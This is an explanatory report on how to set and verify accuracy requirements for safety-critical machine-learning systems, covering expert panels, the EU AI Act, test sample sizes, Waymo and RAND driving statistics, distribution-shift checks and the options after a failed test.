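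Patients' preferences can differ from what professionals expect. In *US women's attitudes to false positive mammography results*, Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues (2000) found that women were highly tolerant of false alarms in breast screening if the screening saved lives. A doctor who sets a strict limit on false alarms to spare patients anxiety may be protecting them from something they would accept. However, the women were answering a survey and did not have to weigh the cost of the extra tests to the health service.

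Patients may care about more than accuracy. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found that people were less willing to use medical care from a machine than from a person, even when the two performed equally well. One reason was that people believed a machine would overlook what was unusual about them. That worry is reasonable for patients with rare conditions, and setting a minimum accuracy for each scenario addresses it better than requiring a higher average would.

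Regulators sometimes use such evidence. In 2015 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a weight-loss implant that had missed its main target in a trial. One reason it gave was a survey in which some patients said they would accept the risks for the expected weight loss. A survey can therefore justify lowering a requirement as well as raising it.

### Who decides under the law

The EU's AI Act leaves the first judgement to the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. Article 10 requires the data for high-risk systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. The data must also suit the place and setting where the system will be used. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", which the provider must declare in the instructions, but neither article gives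 a number.

For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as choosing job applicants, the provider also checks its own compliance. Some biometric systems need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that governments authorise to assess products. National authorities can investigate a system once it is on the market and order the provider to correct or withdraw it.

Article 9 also requires providers to test against measures and thresholds they have defined beforehand, which makes it harder to choose a threshold to fit the result. It doesn't require them to ask operational experts. The Act's preamble says providers should explain their choices and, when relevant, involve experts and outside stakeholders, but a preamble doesn't create a legal duty by itself.

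These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act does not cover military systems. Articles 10 and 15 do not apply directly to civil aircraft and road vehicles. Instead, the EU has to work their requirements into each industry's own rules, and EASA's proposed rules are part of that work.

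Medical-device regulation also starts with the manufacturer, who tells the FDA what the device is for and supplies evidence. The FDA has no general accuracy threshold for AI and instead decides whether the evidence is good enough for the stated use. Many devices reach the market because the manufacturer shows that they are as safe and effective as one already on sale, which makes the older device the baseline. For newer kinds of device, a company may fix its targets before a trial. The developers of IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor, set minimum sensitivity and specificity in advance.

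Other fields could copy how aviation divides this decision. For conventional aircraft systems, regulators define classes of harm, from a slight nuisance to the loss of the aircraft, and set how rare failures in each class must be. The manufacturer, with help from pilots, then judges which class each failure belongs to, and the regulator reviews the result. Pilots can therefore judge, for example, how hard it would be to land without a particular instrument, without having to decide how many crashes society should accept.

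### A procedure for setting the requirement

A hypothetical coastguard wants a model that uses drone video to find people in the sea. The coastguard could set the required accuracy in six steps.

1. **Choose the panel.** It includes drone pilots, rescue swimmers, a search coordinator and someone from a local fishing crew, who might one day be in the water. Engineers explain the measures and answer questions, but they don't vote, and neither does the company selling the model.
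2. **Name the scenarios and assumptions.** Each member separately lists difficult conditions and past searches that went wrong, and the organiser combines the lists. The swimmers mention breaking waves and low sun. The fisherman points out that many crews wear dark oilskins, although the engineers had assumed bright life jackets.
3. **Rank the harms.** Members rank a miss and a false alarm in each scenario. A miss in winter is worse than one in August, because cold water kills faster. A false alarm delays the search by three minutes, which also matters more in winter.
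4. **Set the floors before seeing any results.** Each member privately writes down the lowest acceptable recall and the highest acceptable number of false alarms per hour. The organiser asks about recall twice, once as people found and once as people missed. Members then see one another's answers and reasons without names, and answer again.
5. **Compare the floors with what is possible.** Engineers now show the test results and the likely cost of improvement. If no model reaches a floor, the coastguard can pay for more data, keep human observers for that scenario or accept a lower figure. The head of the coastguard makes that choice and signs it, and the original floor stays in the record.
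6. **Record the reasons.** The record gives the reason for each floor, any disagreement that remains and the changes that would reopen the question.

As an example of the fourth step, suppose the members' first answers for recall on winter nights are 70%, 75%, 80% and 95%. The pilot who wrote 95% explains that the drone usually passes over an area three times by day but has battery for only one pass on a winter night. If the passes were independent, a model with 70% recall would find 97% of people in three passes but only 70% in one. The others hadn't known about the battery limit, and in the second round all four answers are between 90% and 95%.

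The panel chooses 90% and records the drones' battery life as the reason. Two years later the coastguard buys drones that can make three passes on a winter night. The new search coordinator knows from the record that the 90% floor can be reconsidered, but also that three passes may not help much in finding a person in dark oilskins, because the model could miss that person every time.

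## How is it shown that a model meets the requirement, and what follows if it does not?

The coastguard's panel wants a model that finds at least 90% of people in the sea on winter nights. The coastguard could test a model by floating dummies in the water and counting how many it finds. A model that finds nine out of ten seems to meet the requirement, but one with a true recall of 70% would find at least nine about 15% of the time, so the coastguard needs to know how many dummies are enough.

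### How many cases a pass takes

The simplest rule is that a model passes only if it makes no errors at all. A model with a true accuracy of $R$ gets $n$ independent cases right with probability $R^n$. Testers usually choose $n$ so that a model that falls short has at most a 5% chance of passing by luck:

$$R^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so } n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln R}.$$

If the model must pass every test case, testers need 29 cases for a requirement of 90%, 59 for 95% and 299 for 99%. They say that such a pass supports the requirement "at 95% confidence", meaning that a model below the requirement would pass at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that this particular model has a 95% chance of meeting the requirement.

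A test with no errors allowed also rejects many good models. A model that is 98% accurate has only a 30% chance of getting 59 cases in a row right. Testers can allow some errors if they use more cases. With up to $k$ errors allowed, the condition becomes

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} (1-R)^i R^{\,n-i} \le 0.05.$$

| Errors allowed | Cases needed for 95% accuracy | Cases needed for 99% accuracy | Chance that a 98% accurate model passes the 95% test |
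|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 55% |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 | 76% |

Testers have to choose a row before they start. Suppose they plan for 59 cases, see one error, and then decide to continue to 93. This gives a model with exactly 95% accuracy a second chance to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 4.8% to 7.5%, and each further extension raises it again.

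With 200 scenarios and a floor of 95% in each, the shortest test needs 59 cases per scenario, or $200 \times 59 = 11{,}800$ in total. Suppose a model is 94.9% accurate in every scenario, just below the floor. It has a 4.6% chance of passing in each, so a team that approves scenarios one by one would approve about nine of the 200 by mistake. These mistakes are mostly small, because a model that is only 90% accurate in a scenario passes there about once in 500 tries.

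If the model must instead pass in all 200 scenarios, the test will reject nearly all bad models but also nearly all good ones. A model with 99.9% accuracy everywhere would make about 12 errors in 11,800 cases, and a single error is enough to fail. If each scenario had 208 cases and allowed five errors, the same model would almost certainly pass, but the team would need 41,600 cases in total.

All these numbers assume that the cases are independent, and consecutive video frames are not. If a model misses a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next. For $n$ frames that come in clips of $m$ frames each, with a correlation $\rho$ between errors in the same clip, the number of independent cases they are worth is roughly

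$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

A test set of 5,900 frames from 59 clips provides about as much information as 65 independent cases if the correlation between frames in the same clip is 0.9. The same number of frames from ten long clips provides about as much as 11. Separate clips can also share a cause of error, such as a dirty lens on the car that recorded them, so testers should spread the cases over different cars, places and nights.

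### Showing that driverless cars are no deadlier than people

The same formula gives much larger numbers when failures have to be very rare. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, Americans had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven. The distances below are for 95% confidence.

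| What the driving should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than people's, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Cars' own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than people's | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The distance in the second row is much larger because the fleet must drive far enough for deaths to occur and be counted. After $x$ deaths, the margin of error is about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$ times the estimated rate, so a margin of 20% requires 96 deaths. The third row, 11 billion miles, is the distance at which a fleet that really is 20% safer has an 80% chance of showing it. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 500 years to cover that distance.

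Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test-driving them before sale. They noted that even their figures were optimistic, because they treated the human death rate as known and fixed. That rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, so a fleet might spend decades proving that it was safer than the drivers of an earlier generation. The required distance also depends on the choice of 95% confidence. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% for components, which would cut the distance from 275 million miles to about 64 million but let a fleet with a death rate just above the limit pass half the time.

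Fleets have since grown well beyond 100 cars. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the first row. This doesn't settle the question about deaths, because Waymo's comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries and leaves out freeways, whereas the RAND benchmark covers every kind of road. Waymo's software also changed, so no single version drove all those miles. Quartz put the total at over 220 million in March, which implies about 50 million miles in three months. At that pace, 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years.

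The evidence weakens quickly when the record is divided by city or type of crash. Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, Austin or Los Angeles. In Atlanta its cars had driven 8.6 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes. If the cars were only as safe as human drivers, they would still have had a 15% chance ($e^{-1.9}$) of having none, so the clean record there is weak evidence that they are safer. That chance is about 3% in Austin and well under 1% in Los Angeles. Over the whole 271 million miles, the cars had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag went off, against 13 expected of human drivers, a difference that is not statistically significant.

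Large differences in the rates of common events are much easier to prove. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a few million miles would have been enough to detect a difference that large.

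#### Evidence from before the driving

Kalra and Paddock consider only a car's mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a safety engineers' mailing list by a co-author of a later study, objects that nobody would put a car on the road without good reasons to think it safe. The later study therefore examines how much the driving adds to those reasons.

As a simplified example, suppose a new car is either ten times safer than human drivers or twice as deadly, and it drives 100 million miles without a death. The safer car would do this 90% of the time and the deadlier one 11% of the time. If engineers had good reason beforehand to put the chance that the car is the deadlier one at 10%, that chance falls to 1.4%. If they had put it at 50%, it falls only to 11%. According to the post, strong claims remain hard to prove because confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence before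 it.

Waymo says it decides whether its cars are ready by using a safety case, a structured argument supported by tests and analysis, and checks crash rates afterwards. Regulators are moving towards tests of how vehicles behave. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the US government was working on requirements for how autonomous vehicles act on the road. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026), describes NHTSA's plans for its first safety standard on driving ability. The tests would use many controllable vehicles and dummy pedestrians to imitate complex traffic. NHTSA has already tried intersection scenarios with several companies it did not name.

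Such tests can include situations that a fleet might meet once in ten million miles. But repeating one staged intersection 59 times doesn't give 59 independent cases, and if the scenarios are public, developers can tune their cars to them. A regulator could reduce both problems by varying the details at random and keeping some scenarios secret.

### From the test to the whole ODD

A team that has tested a sample of conditions and has a score for each scenario can estimate performance across the whole ODD by weighting the scores by the operational profile, as in the formula for average accuracy. Waymo's figures show why the weights matter. Its cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco but 65% fewer in Los Angeles, and the overall reduction of 82% depends on how much they drove in each city. If they had driven 70% of their miles in Los Angeles and 30% in Phoenix,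 with the same crash rates, the reduction would be 67%.

The human crash rate in a comparison also needs weighting. Waymo's cars go where passengers want to go, and those streets may be busier than average, so the company adjusts each city's human crash rate to match the areas where its cars drive most.

A weighted average also needs a margin of error. If the team tests $n_i$ cases in scenario $i$, the standard error of the average is

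$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2\, \frac{a_i(1-a_i)}{n_i}}.$$

The road-sign model is right on 96% of daytime images and 70% of images from rainy nights. If each score comes from 500 images, and 90% of use is by day and the rest on rainy nights, the model's average accuracy is 93.4%, with a standard error of 0.8 points. At 95% confidence, the test shows only that the average is at least about 92.1%, so it doesn't yet show that the model meets a requirement of 93%.

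This margin is valid only if the team knows the profile. If rainy nights could make up anything from 5% to 20% of use, the average could range from 94.7% to 90.8%. The team could narrow that range by recording where and when people use the system, but not by testing more images. Zhao and colleagues note that data for estimating the profile don't need labels. A month of unlabelled video, sorted by weather and time of day, is enough to check whether the test set resembles actual use in those respects.

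#### Reliability estimates

Zhao and colleagues build both kinds of uncertainty into one estimate. Besides adding up the weighted errors of their small cells, they estimate how uncertain each cell's error and share of use are. This gives the expected error rate, $\mathbb{E}[\lambda]$, an upper limit:

$$\lambda_{\text{upper}} = \mathbb{E}[\lambda] + z\sqrt{\mathbb{V}[\lambda]}$$

Here $\mathbb{V}[\lambda]$ is the variance of the total and $z$ sets the confidence level, for example 1.96 for 97.5%. The method estimates the error in each cell by testing many slight variations of the inputs as well as the original images. A network for CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, was wrong on 8.5% of ordinary test images, but this method gave an expected error rate of 23%.

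The method is still far from a routine test. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so for photographs the researchers examined only the most common cells and gave no upper limit. When a cell contains no data, they treat the model's most frequent answer there as correct. This would hide a region where the model is consistently wrong, and they acknowledge that the assumption fails there. The printed limits also need checking. In the simplest example, the limit is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. The formula gives that limit only if the figure listed as a variance is actually a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the limit should be about 0.9%.

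One of their suggestions, which is useful even without the rest of the method, is to test the conditions that make up, say, 99% of use and assume that the model always fails in the remaining 1%. If the model is at least 98% accurate in the tested conditions, its average accuracy across all use is at least $0.99 \times 0.98 \approx 97\%$. This calculation can't show whether the model meets a floor in the untested conditions.

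#### Test data that are meant to be hard

In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) argue that a good test set should expose errors. In their procedure, engineers measure some property of the test data, such as coverage of the ODD, add cases where the data falls short, and check whether the model's score drops. A drop means that the new cases have exposed a weakness. They tried this with a model that recognises stop signs and one that outlines railway tracks, and both scored lower on the enlarged test sets.

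A test set of hard cases helps engineers find what to fix, but it overstates the error rate in ordinary use. A team that also wants to estimate that rate should keep a representative test set as well, or record the scenario of every hard case so that it can reweight the results.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021) advises US defence evaluators that anyone who tests a model should tell its operators which conditions the test covered. It also warns that a test set is no longer unseen once developers have used it, even if only to report their own score. If they adjust the model after seeing that score, the next score on the same cases will be too high, so evaluators should keep enough unused cases for several tests.

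### How long a pass lasts

Passing a test shows that a model met the requirement under the conditions at the time. In a companion to RAND's study of spare parts, Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) examined data for detecting intruders on a computer network and recognising malware, two tasks in which opponents change the conditions. They found distribution shift in both, and recommend estimating how quickly it makes a model unreliable.

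They call the main check a dataset segmentation test. A team can run one by sorting its labelled data by date, training a model on the oldest segment and testing it on each later one. The results give a data decay rate, which shows how fast the model's accuracy falls as its training data age. If accuracy starts at $a_0$ and falls by a constant proportion $\delta$ each month, then after $t$ months it is $a_0 e^{-\delta t}$, and it reaches the required level $a_{\text{req}}$ after

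$$T = \frac{1}{\delta} \ln\frac{a_0}{a_{\text{req}}}.$$

In an invented example, a malware detector is 96% accurate in its first month and 93% accurate six months later, so $\delta$ is about 0.0053. The detector's shelf life is about 12 months if the requirement is 90%, but four months if it is 94%.

Splitting the data at random would hide this decay, because the model could be trained on this year's malware and tested on last year's. Pendlebury, Jordaney and colleagues (2024) argue in *TESSERACT* that published scores for malware detectors, some with an F1 of 0.99 or more, are inflated by unrealistic test data. The proportion of malware in the test data also matters, because a larger share of a detector's alarms are false when malware is rarer.

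A decay rate may also apply only to the data it was measured on. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Out from the Tesseract*, tested detectors on two widely used collections of Android malware from the same period and found striking differences in performance. Decay can also be sudden, so a shelf life of 12 months may not hold if a new operating system comes out in the third month.

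Training data that goes out of date quickly also limits how good a model can get. If a team collects 1,000 labelled attacks a month and they stay useful for a year, it will never have more than 12,000 useful examples. Steier and colleagues also conclude that the need for recent data restricts the amount available and therefore the model's performance.

#### Detecting a shift without labels

As a further check, Steier and colleagues recommend well-known statistical tests such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two samples of one measurement. For every value $x$, a program calculates the share of each sample that is no larger than $x$. The test statistic is the widest gap between the two shares:

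$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{old}}(x) - F_{\text{new}}(x) \right|$$

Suppose 40% of network connections in the training data lasted a second or less, compared with 65% of last week's connections. $D$ is then at least 0.25. With 1,000 connections in each sample, $D$ would exceed about 0.06 by chance less than 5% of the time, so the traffic has clearly changed. The test needs no labels, so a team can run it every night.

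The nightly test doesn't show whether a change in the data matters. With a million connections in each sample, a gap of $D = 0.002$ is enough to trigger an alarm, although it would probably have no effect on accuracy. The test can also miss a harmful change. If attackers learn to imitate the length of ordinary connections, $D$ may stay near zero while the detector misses more attacks. The test also compares only one measurement at a time, so it can miss a new combination of familiar values. The team still needs some fresh labelled cases to measure accuracy, and can use the nightly test to decide when to collect them.

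A passing result stops being valid as soon as the model changes. The release that caused Waymo's school-bus violations replaced software that had apparently handled buses better, so evidence from the earlier version no longer applied to how the software behaved around school buses.

### What to do after a failure

The team should first check whether the model has failed or the test was too short. Two errors in 59 cases is a score of 96.6%, but this doesn't show with 95% confidence that the model meets a 95% requirement. Even a model with a true accuracy of 98% makes at least two errors in 59 cases about a third of the time. The sensible response is a longer test on new cases, with the number of permitted errors fixed in advance. A model that meets the requirement is unlikely to make twelve errors in 59 cases, so that result suggests the model has failed.

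Suppose the camera system that warns drivers of obstacles clearly fails on snowy nights. The team has five main options.

| Response | When it makes sense | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Collect more data | accuracy is still rising as data are added | the cause is poor visibility, which more images won't fix |
| Narrow the permitted conditions | people can recognise and avoid snowy nights | the snow starts during the journey |
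| Detect unfamiliar inputs and hand over to a person | someone is ready to take over in time | the monitor misses the cases where the model is wrong |
| Lower the requirement openly | the original figure was stricter than the work needs | the new figure merely fits the result |
| Do not deploy | errors would do more harm than going without | people lose the benefit in other conditions |

Extra data can come from targeted recording, simulation or staged events. After retraining, the team has to test the model on images from snowy nights it has not used before. A good score on the images that revealed the failure is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the team used those images to guide it.

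#### Narrowing the conditions

Waymo narrowed its permitted conditions in 2026 by restricting freeway driving, because its cars had trouble with roadworks. Most stretches of freeway have no roadworks, so the restriction was broader than the problem. That was probably unavoidable, because a car's map shows which roads are freeways, but the car may not detect new roadworks until it reaches them. A restriction works only if the vehicle or its operator can recognise the restricted condition in time.

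Lifting a restriction requires separate evidence. Waymo's cars began returning to freeways nine days after the company started updating them, and California later ordered them off again. The benchmarks in Waymo's comparison with human drivers exclude freeways, so the comparison could not have shown whether the cars were ready to return. A better basis for the decision would have been a number of independent encounters with varied roadworks, set before the update.

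Narrowing the ODD also raises average accuracy without improving the model. If snowy nights make up 5% of use, and the camera system is 70% accurate on them and 96% accurate the rest of the time, excluding them raises its average from 94.7% to 96%. Anyone who compares the two figures needs to know that the ODD has changed.

#### Handing over to a person

Sahu and Carlan recommend a monitor that withholds the model's output when an input is unlike the data the team has tested. Suppose a model makes 70 errors in 1,000 cases, and a monitor withholds 100 of its outputs, including 40 of the errors. The model then has 30 errors in the remaining 900 cases, so its accuracy rises from 93% to 96.7%. If a person gets 90 of the 100 withheld cases right, the system as a whole is 96% accurate. Withholding 100 outputs at random would leave the model's accuracy at 93%.

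The requirement should therefore apply to the model, the monitor and the person together, and limit how many cases the person receives. Otherwise a developer could meet any accuracy figure by withholding everything difficult. Sahu and Carlan suggest measuring the remaining risk by the errors that get past the monitor. The model's own confidence may be a poor monitor, as it was in the Air Force's target-recognition program.

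Handing over also takes time. A radiologist can look at a withheld X-ray an hour later, but a driver may have a second or two. Tesla's Cybercab, which carries passengers in Austin and Dallas, has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody inside can take over. Such a car has to stop safely by itself or ask a remote assistant for help, and in the January school-bus case the assistant gave the wrong answer.

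#### Lowering the requirement

Two errors in 59 cases support an accuracy of at least about 89.7% at 95% confidence. A team that wanted 95% accuracy could lower its requirement to 89% so that the model passes. If it would have done the same for any model with that result, its real requirement was 89% from the start. If it would have gone as low as necessary, it had no requirement. Every model would have passed, so a reader told that the model "met its accuracy requirement" would learn nothing about how good it is.

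Teams face real pressure to change the required accuracy figure. MIT Lincoln Laboratory notes that it is easy to take shortcuts in setting and checking requirements when money and time are short. Fixing the figure in advance prevents a team from changing it without anyone outside the team knowing.

Lowering a requirement can still be right. A clinic with no radiologist, for example, had good reason to want even a tuberculosis program that missed the 2014 target. That reason depends on the clinic's alternatives, so it would have been just as good before anyone saw the scores. The team can ask operational experts who haven't seen the results whether they would accept the lower figure. If they would, the team should record both figures and the reason for the change, then test the model on new cases, because the lower figure was chosen to fit the results on the old cases.

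#### Not deploying, or deploying a little

If none of these responses is good enough, the model should stay out of use, at least in the conditions where it failed. But withholding it does harm when current practice is worse, and sometimes the missing evidence can come only from use. Kalra and Paddock therefore suggest pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share the liability, along with rules that regulators plan to revise as evidence arrives. Scheduled reviews make later changes to a requirement easier to defend, if everyone knows beforehand what evidence would tighten or loosen it.

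A team can collect evidence with less risk where a person already does the work. For example, the coastguard could run a rejected model on live video from winter searches while its observers work as before and never see the output. Each search adds another independent case for the next test if the coastguard learns who was in the water and where.
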